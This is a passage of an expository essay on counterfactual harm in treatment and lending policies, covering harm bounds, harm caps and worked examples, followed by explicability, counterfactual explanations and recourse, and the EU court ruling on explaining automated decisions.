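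In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. This is harm, because he would have been unhurt without the fence and the collision. But it is not *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. The driver may insist that he could have swerved safely if the car had warned him. If he is right, and the model includes a warning as an option, the car did him strict harm. He and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options the car had, rather than about the definition of harm.

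Richens and colleagues offer a counterexample. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the other sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the rival account implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

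The accounts can also give different results for ordinary treatments. If survival is the default and both drugs are available, the rival account implies that the first drug harms any patient who dies on it but would have survived on the second. Assuming that allergies are unrelated to the other responses, each drug harms 16 patients in every 100 on this account, so it no longer gives a reason to prefer the first. But when the only choice is between one drug and no drug, both accounts count the same treated patients as harmed. Much of policy learning concerns such yes-or-no decisions, so the choice of baseline usually matters more there than the choice between these accounts.

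### Should harm that nobody can observe change a decision?

Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller, in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), argue that doctors should consider how an individual would respond both with and without treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They reanalyse an example in which a randomised trial finds that 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. There are also records of patients who chose for themselves:

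| Per 100 patients | Took the drug, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Declined, recovered | Declined, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Women | 19 | 51 | 21 | 9 |

The trial implies that 49 of the 100 men would recover if all of them took the drug, and 21 if none did. The men who chose the drug account for all 49, so none of the 30 who declined it would have recovered with it. But 21 of those 30 recovered without it, so the drug would have harmed them. Those 21 are also all the men who would recover if nobody took the drug, so none of the 49 who took it and recovered would have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps 49 men in every 100 and harms 21. The same reasoning shows that it helps 28 women in every 100 and harms none.

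Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a man without knowing which choice he would have made. Dawid and Senn would treat him, because treatment raises his chance of recovery from 21% to 49%. If the doctor counts a harm three times as heavily as a benefit, the harm outweighs the benefit by 63 to 49, and she withholds treatment. Applying her rule to all men would mean 28 fewer recoveries per 100, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they favour neither side, likewise point out that when a disease is fatal, more people in general die under policies that maximise counterfactual utilities.

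Critics also doubt that the strata mean anything. Dawid and Senn argue that a patient has a definite pair of potential outcomes only if the world is fully deterministic, and that even then we could not use information we don't have. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's analysis "utterly meaningless" and also worries about counterfactual approaches to algorithmic fairness. Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients almost never learn their stratum, so nobody can directly check whether a policy achieved its intended utility.

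The defenders think the example shows why the information matters. In the trial alone, the drug looks the same for both sexes, but the trial and the records together show that it harms a fifth of men and no women. They also suggest a better policy for men. If the clinic asks each man what he wants and follows his choice, 70 in every 100 men recover instead of 49.

Dawid and Senn can accept that policy, because a man's preference is another covariate, and the ordinary rule already uses covariates to maximise expected recoveries. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that adding records to a trial raises the lowest possible harm rate exactly when knowing patients' preferences would improve decisions under the ordinary approach. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial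 settings.

They make a similar argument about US malpractice law, which defenders cite because it asks whether an injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's action. A court that requires certainty can reach the same verdict from two ordinary predictions: that the patient was sure to die with the treatment and sure to live without it.

The critics have the better case when a man's preference is unknown and he cares only about recovering, since withholding the drug more than halves his chances. But their example depends on a weight of three. At any weight below 49/21, about 2.3, the doctor would treat him even while giving harm extra importance. Counterfactual information can also matter when using it doesn't reduce the number of recoveries. If the clinic has equal numbers of men and women, has doses for only half of them and cannot ask what they want, treating all the men produces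 as many recoveries as treating all the women. The ordinary rule ranks the two options equally, but only treating the men harms anyone, which seems a good reason to treat the women.

But harm can rarely be known this exactly. The trial and the records must describe the same kind of patients, which Dawid and Senn consider implausible. They cite an arthritis trial whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols but had importantly different patients. The example also depends on the figures in the trial and the records matching exactly. Suppose the trial results were the same, but the records showed that of every 100 patients, 20 had taken the drug and recovered, 50 had taken it and not recovered, 10 had declined it and recovered, and 20 had declined it and not recovered. The drug could then help 28 to 40 patients and harm 0 to 12. A clinic that counted a harm four times as heavily as a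 benefit could not tell whether to give the drug.

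## Limiting harm that cannot be observed

A clinic may want to limit the harm its policy does, but it cannot measure that harm even with a perfect trial. The first section described two models of a drug that predict the same trial results. In one model the drug affects nobody, and in the other it helps half of all patients and harms the rest. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) raises the same problem for a company that shows a new version of its product to a random half of its users. If the click rate is 50% with both versions, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 50%, no matter how many users take part.

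Kallus proves that the harm rate is identified only in unusual cases. Wherever the policy would change the decision for people with the same covariates, their outcome must be certain under at least one of the two decisions. For example, if every untreated patient of a certain kind dies, treatment cannot leave any of them worse off. The theorem assumes no unmeasured confounding, so it does not cover the example in the previous section, where patients' choices of treatment gave information about how they would respond.

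### From two averages to a range

Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients recover without a drug and 70% recover with it. The patients whom the drug harms would recover without it, so there are at most 60 of them in every 100. They would also fail to recover with it, and only 30 in every 100 fail. The drug therefore harms at most 30. It may also harm nobody, since the averages would be the same if 60 patients recovered either way and 10 recovered only with the drug. Writing $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the recovery rates without and with treatment,

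$$\max\{0,\ \mu_0-\mu_1\}\ \le\ P(\text{harmed})\ \le\ \min\{\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1\}.$$

Every value in this range fits the trial. Three of the possible populations, per 100 patients, are:

| Helped | Harmed | Well either way | Ill either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 28 | 18 | 42 | 12 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tighten the upper bound by assuming that the two potential outcomes are non-negatively correlated among people with the same covariates. Patients who would recover without the drug are then at least as likely as others to recover with it. So of the 60 patients who would recover untreated, at least 70%, or 42, would also recover with the drug, and the drug harms at most 18. In general, the bound is $\mu_0(1-\mu_1)$, the harm rate if the two outcomes are independent.

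Li and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a patient's general health affects both outcomes. The assumption is often plausible, but no data can test it. Each row of the table implies a different correlation, and any correlation between about −0.53 and 0.80 is compatible with this trial. The assumption can also be badly wrong, as it is for the men in Pearl and Mueller's example, none of whom would recover both with and without the drug. Their true harm rate was 0.21. A trial alone would put it between 0 and 0.21, but the assumption would lower the upper limit to 0.11. A drug that cured one form of a disease and worsened another could produce such a pattern. The argument from general health also weakens as a clinic records more about its patients' health, because the correlation has to hold among patients with the same records.

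Better records narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose half the patients are young and recover 90% of the time untreated and 95% treated, while the old recover 30% of the time untreated and 45% treated. The overall rates are still 60% and 70%. But the drug can harm at most 5% of the young and 30% of the old, so the overall limit falls from 30% to 17.5%. If patients' outcomes with and without treatment are non-negatively correlated within each age group, the limit falls to 10.5%.

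The lower bound matters when a policy treats a group that does worse with treatment on average, because the policy must then harm some of the group's members. A policy that maximises reward without restrictions on its form avoids treating such groups, so, as Kallus shows, it is always possible that it harms nobody. A trial can never prove that this policy causes harm, even when it cannot rule harm out. Any argument for restricting the policy must therefore rely on the upper bound or on an assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

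A larger average effect also lowers the upper bound on the harm rate. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the harm rate among people with average effect $\tau$ is at most $(1-\tau)^2/4$. This bound is 1% for an effect of 0.8 and about 20% for an effect of 0.1.

### Maximising reward under a cap

Li and colleagues turn the tighter bound into a constraint on the policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \text{reward}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\big[\pi(X)\,\mu_0(X)\{1-\mu_1(X)\}\big]\le\lambda,$$

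where $\lambda$ is the highest harm rate the decision maker will accept. A more cautious version uses $\min\{\mu_0(X),1-\mu_1(X)\}$ instead of the product and needs no assumption about correlation. They estimate the reward and the product bound with formulas like the doubly robust one in the first section, but the formula for harm is less forgiving. One of its terms uses the modelled recovery rate without treatment and does not correct it. Even if the treatment probabilities are right, a model that overstates this rate makes a policy look safer than it is.

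Testing the method requires knowing whom treatment would harm, which no real dataset records. Li and colleagues therefore took the covariates from two real studies and simulated each person's outcome with and without treatment. IHDP has 672 children, some of whom received specialist home visits, and JOBS has 2,570 adults, some of whom received job training. In the simulated data, treatment would harm 65 of the children and 252 of the adults. Li and colleagues allowed a policy to harm up to a fifth of these, 13 children or 50 adults. The table gives averages over 100 runs in which treatment costs nothing. The advertiser's reward, described earlier, counts good outcomes only among people who receive the treatment, and "net gain" is how many more good outcomes a policy produces than treating nobody.

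| Data and reward | Policy | Reward | Net gain | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, all good outcomes | Reward only | 571 | 158 | 19.1 |
| | Cap on product bound | 497 | 84 | 10.3 |
| | Cap on cautious bound | 460 | 49 | 6.0 |
| IHDP, advertiser's reward | Reward only | 549 | 139 | 64.4 |
| | Cap on product bound | 101 | 44 | 9.6 |
| | Cap on cautious bound | 74 | 32 | 5.4 |
| JOBS, all good outcomes | Reward only | 1,799 | 584 | 113.7 |
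| | Cap on product bound | 1,453 | 237 | 43.2 |
| | Cap on cautious bound | 1,325 | 114 | 16.8 |

Average harm stays below the cap in every case, but the cap reduces benefit by more than the rewards suggest. In the first IHDP comparison, the product bound lowers the reward by only 13%, because most of the reward comes from children who would do well without any visits, but it lowers the net gain by 47%. The capped policy harms about 9 fewer children and helps about 83 fewer, so it gives up more than nine benefits for each harm it prevents. Even someone who counted a harm three times as heavily as a benefit would prefer the uncapped policy.

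The cap makes more sense under the advertiser's reward. Without it, the policy treats almost everyone and harms 64 of the 65 people it could harm. The product bound prevents 55 of these harms but also loses about 150 benefits, fewer than three for each harm prevented. The reward falls by 82% because the advertiser earns nothing from people who do not see the advertisement. That drop matters to the advertiser but is a poor measure of what everyone else loses under the cap.

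The simulation is the best case for the product bound because Li and colleagues drew each person's two outcomes independently given the covariates, which makes the bound equal the true harm rate. If the outcomes were negatively correlated, a policy could meet the estimated cap and still harm more people than the cap allows. They also set the cap at a fifth of the people whom treatment would harm, a number that no real clinic would know.

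### What later methods promise

Methods published since then differ in their guarantees and in what they assume about how a person's two outcomes are related.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about the two outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Harm rate within a cap, in large samples | None, a minimum correlation or independence | Simulation: harm falls from 0.15 to 0.05, reward from 0.56 to 0.52 |
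| *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Less harm through a penalty, but no chosen cap | A full joint model, with a correlation that the user supplies | Four invented patients: harm falls from 1/2 to 1/4, total outcome from 30 to 29 |
| *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* | Harm rate within a cap, in trials of any size | None | If treatment helps 60% and harms 40%, a 5% cap allows it for one person in eight |
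| *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* | Worst-case harm within a budget, if average outcomes are known | None, or a minimum degree of association | 70 extra successes with at most 10 people harmed |
| Yan and colleagues | A range for the harm along each causal path, but no policy | None, but the mediator must meet further conditions | Each of two paths harms half the people, yet the total harm is zero |

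Wu and colleagues show that capping harm is equivalent to giving it a weight $w$, as in the previous section. If treatment costs nothing, the best policy under a cap treats people when the share helped is more than $w$ times the share harmed, and a lower cap requires a larger $w$. The weight that matches a given cap depends on the patients, so a 5% cap could imply a weight of 2 at one hospital and 10 at another.

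They also let experts supply a minimum value for the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes, using

$$P(\text{harmed}\mid x)=\mu_0(1-\mu_1)-\rho\sqrt{\mu_0(1-\mu_0)\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)}.$$

With recovery rates of 60% and 70%, assuming a correlation of at least 0.1 between the outcomes lowers the upper limit on the harm rate from 18% to about 16%. If the experts are wrong, the harm rate can exceed the cap. In a simulation where the outcomes were independent, this assumption led to a harm rate slightly above the 5% cap.

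Wu and colleagues then studied 5,735 intensive-care patients, 38% of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days. A rule based only on average effects would give the catheter to 75% of patients. With a 5% cap, the two most cautious rules would give it to 38–40%, about as many as the doctors did, but to different patients. These two rules had higher estimated survival and less estimated harm than the doctors' decisions. Wu and colleagues put the doctors' harm rate between 5.5% and 7.9%. The comparison is biased towards the new rules because it uses the same models to choose patients and to estimate survival and harm. A controversial 1996 study of these patients had suggested that the catheter might harm many of them, which is also some reason to doubt a rule that gives it to 75% of them.

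### Which patients to switch first

Most of these methods compare one treatment with none. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* starts from the treatments people now receive and covers how to choose whom to switch, given a limit on total harm. The clinic ranks people by the benefit of switching divided by the largest harm the switch could do, just as it would rank purchases by benefit per dollar under a fixed budget. In the paper's example, each patient in two groups receives one of three treatments. The table shows what would happen if 100 patients in each row switched to the best treatment for their group.

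| Group and present treatment | Successes now | Successes after switching | Gain | Most it could harm | Gain divided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, treatment 0 | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Group 1, treatment 2 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Group 2, treatment 0 | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Group 2, treatment 1 | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

A clinic that looked only at gains would start with the first row. If it may harm at most 10 people, it could switch only 67 patients, which would add 33 successes. If it started with the second row instead, it could switch all 200 patients in the last two rows and add 70 successes. The order depends partly on the correlation between outcomes, which can't be tested. If that correlation is non-negative, the first row moves up to second place, ahead of the last row.

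The paper also proves that, when outcomes are simply good or bad, the best plan moves patients only to the best treatment for their group, never to an intermediate one. With graded outcomes, an intermediate treatment can be safer. Suppose the present treatment gives 30% of patients a score of 2 and the rest 0, a second gives everyone 1, and a third gives 60% of patients 2 and the rest 0. Moving everyone to the second treatment raises the average score from 0.6 to 1, and the losses of patients who do worse come to at most 0.3 points when averaged over all patients. Moving two thirds of patients to the third treatment achieves the same average score, but those losses could reach 0.4 points.

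Rankings of this kind need a lot of data. The paper applies them to 987 patients in a breast cancer trial with ten treatment arms, with tumour disappearance as the outcome. Ranking by gain puts one switch in the top tier, a move away from the standard treatment for triple-negative cancers, while the worst-case ranking puts three there. But in simulations with the trial's sample sizes, the rankings recovered only about half of the true top three or top six. The paper presents the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice, partly because the trial changed its treatment probabilities as results came in.

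### A guarantee for small samples

Estimation error can also push harm above a cap that would hold with unlimited data. To address this, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* uses a policy that tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm the new patient, and recommends treatment only if the p-value is at or below the cap $\alpha$.

Such a test would normally compare the new patient with past patients whom treatment is known to harm, but harm cannot be observed, so no such patients can be identified. However, a treated patient who recovered cannot belong to the harmed stratum, and neither can an untreated patient who stayed ill. The method uses observable stand-ins for harm and, for each kind of patient, relies on the treatment arm that provides the more precise one.

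If the data come from a randomised trial and new patients resemble those in it, the guarantee holds even if the outcome model is wrong. A poor model makes the policy less useful but not less safe, which is a considerable advantage over methods whose safety depends on an accurate estimate of the harm bound. With observational records, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples, and either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model must be correct.

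Like a regret bound, the guarantee averages over possible datasets, so an unlucky sample can produce a policy that exceeds the cap. The cap also limits the people harmed as a share of the whole population, not of those treated. A policy that treats a tenth of the population could harm half of the people it treats and still meet a 5% cap. All that harm could fall on one small group, as it could under the other caps on population harm discussed here.

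### Harm over time and along causal paths

When a clinic makes a series of decisions, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a penalty for the estimated harm of each one. It estimates that harm with a *copula*, a model that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. In the version based on the normal distribution, the harm rate of decision $a$ compared with $a'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a')-r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

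where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations under the two decisions, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose treatment raises the average outcome by 1 point and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36% if $\rho=0$ and 13% if $\rho=0.9$. Since no data can reveal $\rho$, the paper recommends repeating the analysis with several values.

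The penalty also compares outcomes one step at a time. An operation that leaves a patient weaker this month but healthier for years afterwards incurs the penalty this month, although the later benefits still count towards the policy's value. A clinic would therefore have to choose the step length carefully.

Harm is much easier to measure in a simulator, where one can replay the same events with a different decision. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses such comparisons to train simulated vehicles. Ordinary safety constraints penalise a vehicle for every collision, even unavoidable ones. The paper's constraint compares the learned policy with a safe default, such as braking, and penalises only the damage that the default would have avoided. On a track with uncertain friction and in a parking task with a tractor-trailer, it produced safer policies than the existing methods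 tested. Clinicians cannot replay a patient's illness, so this success does not carry over to medicine.

A clinic might also want to know how a treatment does harm. Yan and colleagues split the harm of a drug with a mediator $M$, such as toxicity, into two rates:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{direct harm}&=P\{Y(1,M(0))<Y(0,M(0))\}\\ \text{indirect harm}&=P\{Y(1,M(1))<Y(1,M(0))\}\end{aligned}$$

Direct harm is the share of patients whom the drug would leave worse off if their toxicity stayed at its untreated level. Indirect harm is the share whom the added toxicity then leaves worse off. The two need not add up to total harm, as the example in the previous section showed.

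These rates are even harder to identify than total harm. Identifying the average outcomes requires the assumptions behind path-specific effects, and even under those assumptions the joint distribution remains unknown, so the rates can only be bounded. In Yan and colleagues' example of a drug whose two paths always offset each other, the average outcome is one half in all three situations. Without covariates that distinguish the two kinds of patient, the bounds for direct, indirect and total harm are all 0 to 50%, although the true rates are 50%, 50% and 0. The decomposition is therefore most useful when good covariates are available, and it may then help a drug developer judge whether reducing toxicity is worth the effort.

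### Who sets the cap

None of these methods determines what the cap should be. Li and colleagues leave the question to future research. Wu and colleagues suggest trying several weights on harm and calculating the cap that each implies, which at least lets people see both the weight and the cap before they decide. In the IHDP experiment, a committee that knew it would lose nine benefits for each harm prevented might well choose a looser cap.

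The people who run a policy are not well placed to decide alone how much harm to allow. A clinic may prefer a cap that is too low, because patients who get worse after a treatment complain more than patients who never hear of a treatment that would have helped them. An advertiser has an incentive to set the cap too high. Patients bear both the harm and the lost benefit, so they should have a say, and a regulator or ethics committee could give them one. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* suggests a more limited role for regulators, who could withdraw the treatments ranked most urgent to replace for a given type of patient and leave doctors and patients to choose among the rest.

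Whoever sets the cap must also decide which outcomes it covers, because a cap on deaths alone would not limit other harms, such as serious bleeding. Wu and colleagues cite a trial of the drug Xigris in 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. The drug reduced deaths within 28 days by 6 percentage points, from 31%, but a separate analysis associated it with a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding.

### When caution keeps people from useful treatment

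Suppose the clinic with recovery rates of 60% and 70% caps harm at 10% of its patients and makes no assumption about correlation. The drug could harm up to 30% of those who take it, so the clinic may give it to only a third of its patients, chosen at random if it knows nothing else about them. On average, this gains 33 recoveries per 1,000 patients, compared with 100 if everyone were treated. If the clinic assumes the correlation is non-negative, it can treat 56% of patients and gain 56 recoveries. The more cautious policy therefore gives up 67 recoveries per 1,000 patients on average, whether or not the drug harms anyone.

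The benefit lost to caution is smallest when few people recover without treatment. If a drug raises recovery from 5% to 25%, it can harm at most 5% of patients, so a clinic with a 10% cap on harm can treat everyone. The bound is most restrictive when the recovery rate is about half both with and without the drug, as with many mild conditions. In those cases the worst case is often far-fetched, because nearly everyone who recovers untreated would have to fail to recover with the drug.

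The effect of a harm cap also depends on which decision counts as the baseline. If the clinic already gives everyone the drug, withdrawing it would harm between 10% and 40% of patients. With a 10% worst-case cap, the clinic could then withdraw the drug from only a quarter of them, although the same cap would have let it introduce the drug for at most a third. A worst-case cap therefore makes it harder to change the existing policy, even when that policy is bad.

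Better information can reduce this loss without relaxing the cap. In the earlier example, the drug could harm at most 5% of young patients and 30% of old patients. Once the clinic records age, it can treat all the young and half of the old under the same 10% cap. Its gain rises from 33 to about 62 recoveries per 1,000 patients, with no assumption about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related.

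## Explicability: decisions that can be explained and answered for

A clinic can cap the harm its policy does, and a bank can stop race from influencing its loans, without any patient or applicant knowing. *Explicability* is the principle that people should be able to find out how an institution makes its decisions and who answers for them. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) divides it into *intelligibility* (how a system works) and *accountability* (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi and Cowls want systems to be intelligible to patients and customers as well as to engineers.

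An institution can explain its decisions without being accountable for them, and vice versa. A lender may publish a simple rule but employ nobody with the power to correct a mistake, and a hospital may accept full responsibility for a model that none of its staff understand. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) lists interpretability and accountability as separate properties.

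### A value in itself or a means to others

Floridi and Cowls think explicability matters because it enables the other four principles. A well-known medical example supports this view. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the records because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. A doctor who could read the rule would have noticed the problem at once, but testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed it.

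If that is the whole case for explicability, it is valuable only as a means. Some critics conclude that it is not an ethical principle, only a way to get the information we need to apply the real ones. We could then do without it wherever another check worked better. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right to one.

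Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), goes further and argues that the principle makes AI redundant. To judge an explanation, we must already know which considerations are acceptable, and if we know that, we can program them directly. This conclusion does not seem to follow. A college can know that test scores are an acceptable reason and race is not, but still need data to decide how much weight to give test scores compared with school grades.

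The best case for explicability as more than a check starts from the person the decision affects. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to put their interests to decision makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. She thinks this matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot opt out of. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision makers owe people a duty of consideration, which using an opaque system can violate. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it.

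The two lenders described earlier make the same decisions, one with a rule that fits on a postcard and the other with a model nobody can follow. Even if a perfect audit found both fair and harmless, an applicant to the second lender still could not work out how to qualify or notice an error in her file. Explicability may still be a means to an end here, but that end is her control over her own affairs, which an auditor cannot exercise for her.

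### The rule, the decision and the reasons for the rule

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of annual income and two points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. Marta earns €36,000 and has been in her job for five years. The lender refuses her and could explain three different things.

| What to explain | The lender's answer |
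|---|---|
| How the rule works | Income in thousands of euros, plus twice the years in the current job, must reach 50 |
| Why it refused Marta | 36 + 10 = 46, which is 4 points short |
| Why it chose this rule | Among rules this simple, it had the highest estimated profit; the lender permits time in the job as a reason even though childcare shortens it more often for women |

If the lender had recorded the wrong starting date for Marta's job, she would need the second answer to discover the mistake. That answer would not help her argue that time in the job should not count, because that complaint concerns the reward and the permitted paths. Vredenburgh argues for a right to both causal and normative explanations, and the normative kind must include the reasons for the rule. Technical work on explanation mostly covers the first two rows. But data cannot settle the choices in the third, such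 as what to reward, how much harm to allow and which influences of sex to permit, so those are the choices that somebody most needs to answer for.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders commit to those choices in advance. A lender publishes a causal graph marking each path from the protected attribute as allowed or forbidden, and attaches a signed record to every decision identifying the graph's version. If someone later complains, the lender cannot claim that its model was using education all along.

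They tested the idea on 10,000 artificial credit applicants, measuring the share whose decision would change if sex changed only along the forbidden paths. The share was 43% when they built direct discrimination into the data, and zero when sex acted only through permitted variables. But when they left the direct path out of the graph, the measure fell to 1.2% and the audit missed the discrimination. A signature therefore proves what the lender committed to, but it doesn't prove that the lender's graph is correct. The two experts who drew the graph also agreed less about which arrows to permit than about which arrows exist.

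### Policies short enough to read

The most direct way to make a policy intelligible is to search only among policies that people can read. One such policy is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree of depth two uses at most two questions per person to sort everyone into at most four groups.

In the clinic example from the first section, a rule with a single severity cut-off achieved only half of the possible gain. A tree with two questions ("At least moderately ill?" and, if so, "Severely ill?") can pick out the moderately ill patients and achieve all of it. How much gain is lost by making a policy readable depends on whether its form suits the problem. With few records, a short tree may do better than a complex policy, because less flexible policy classes need less data.

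*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) measures how much performance is lost by using simple rules for bail decisions. The rules are weighted checklists, much like the one Marta's lender uses, that a judge can add up without a computer. The paper estimates what would have happened under each rule, including to defendants whom judges had detained. The checklists did better than the judges and about as well as random forests, which combine many large trees and used all the available information. The basic result held in 22 other decision tasks. The comparison with judges assumes no unmeasured confounding, and simple rules would probably lose more where the relevant information is an image or a long text. For ordinary case files, though, an institution that says it needs an opaque model should have to show how much better the model performs than a simple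 rule.

Correcting an interpretable policy for fairness can make it unreadable. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, which assigns Swiss jobseekers to employment programmes, first adjusts their records to remove the link with protected attributes. A decision tree learned from the adjusted records has cut-offs in adjusted units, which mean nothing to a caseworker, so the method translates them back into the original units. It improved fairness substantially with a relatively small loss in expected employment. But if the adjustment differs by sex, so do the translated cut-offs, and anyone who reads the policy can see a difference in treatment that an opaque model would have hidden.

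Long series of decisions are harder to explain. Nowé (2024), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning*, observes that deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with large neural networks, allows much more complex behaviour but makes policies less transparent. One response is *policy distillation*, which trains a smaller policy to imitate the large one. If the institution then uses the small policy, people can read the rule that governs them. If it keeps the large policy and offers the small one as an explanation, the explanation is wrong wherever the two differ.

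### "Approved, had your income been higher"

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to someone's record that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in 2017. For a person with record $x$ whom the policy refuses, one looks for the nearest record that it would approve:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(x')=1,$$

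where $d$ measures how far apart two records are. The lender can find $x^*$ by trying different inputs, without revealing how its model works.

Marta's refusal has at least two such explanations. The lender would have approved her if her income had been €40,000, or if she had been in her job for seven years. Which explanation is "nearest" depends on how much income the lender chooses to treat as equal to a year in the job. Both are true of the lender's rule, and neither requires a causal model, because each changes one entry on the form and leaves the others alone, as the name-swap audits did.

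Marta, however, wants to know what to do. *Recourse* is an action that would get her a different decision, and actions have side effects. Suppose she takes the explanation about income as advice and moves to an employer who pays €40,000. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she now has 40 points instead of 46. If her new pay stays the same, she will need five years there to qualify.

The explanation about time in the job is misleading too, in the opposite direction. Suppose that, at her present employer, income in thousands of euros is

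$$I=24+2T+U,$$

where $T$ is years in the job and $U$ is a background factor. Marta's record gives $U=36-24-10=2$. If she stays one more year, $T$ becomes 6 and her income rises to $24+12+2=38$, so she has $38+12=50$ points and the lender approves her. The counterfactual explanation implied that she had to wait two years, because it held her pay fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, make this general criticism and propose recommending interventions in a causal model instead of changes to a record.

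Causal recourse can also reveal unfairness that isn't visible in the rule itself. If Marta's employer gave women a raise of only €1,000 a year, she would have 49 points after one year and would need a second year to qualify. A man with the same record would qualify after one, even though the lender treats them identically today.

Even correct causal advice is only a forecast, because Marta's employer may freeze pay or the lender may raise its threshold before she returns. Staying in a job may also raise her points without making her more likely to repay. If many applicants follow the advice just to gain points, the lender will have reason to change the rule. A lender that recommends an action should therefore say how long it will honour the recommendation.

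### Whether explanations expose unfair decisions

Experiments give only limited evidence that seeing explanations makes people better at spotting unfair decisions, as it should if explanations are a means of checking fairness.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) showed people biased models' predictions, with and without an explanation of which features mattered. Explanations helped people notice bias when the model used the protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations also made people more inclined to agree with the biased model. Telling participants how the proxy related to the protected attribute, or that the model was biased, helped when the model used a proxy.

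In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people guess occupations from short biographies, with an AI recommending an answer. Explanations that highlighted words did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. People overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were associated with gender and irrelevant to the job, but accepted the AI's stereotyped errors when the words looked relevant.

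These findings fit the distinction between direct and indirect effects. A list of important features can show that a model uses sex, but not that "years in the current job" carries an influence of childcare, because that influence lies outside the model. It also cannot show that a refusal was a mistake, since an accurate account of how the lender reached 46 points is equally accurate whether or not Marta would have repaid. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes recent German research that similarly concluded that the most popular explanation methods mathematically cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. Kareem and Çeliktaş add that an institution can pick, after the fact, whichever explanation method makes its model look least biased.

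Taylor is therefore right to prefer judging outcomes when the concern is discrimination, because detecting it requires many decisions and a causal model rather than one letter. But an error in one person's file barely affects any average, and that person is often the only one who would recognise it.

### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). When one company makes an assessment and another acts on it, as happened here, perhaps nobody will feel obliged to answer for the decision.

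The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that means. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release, sets out the main points:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
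- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
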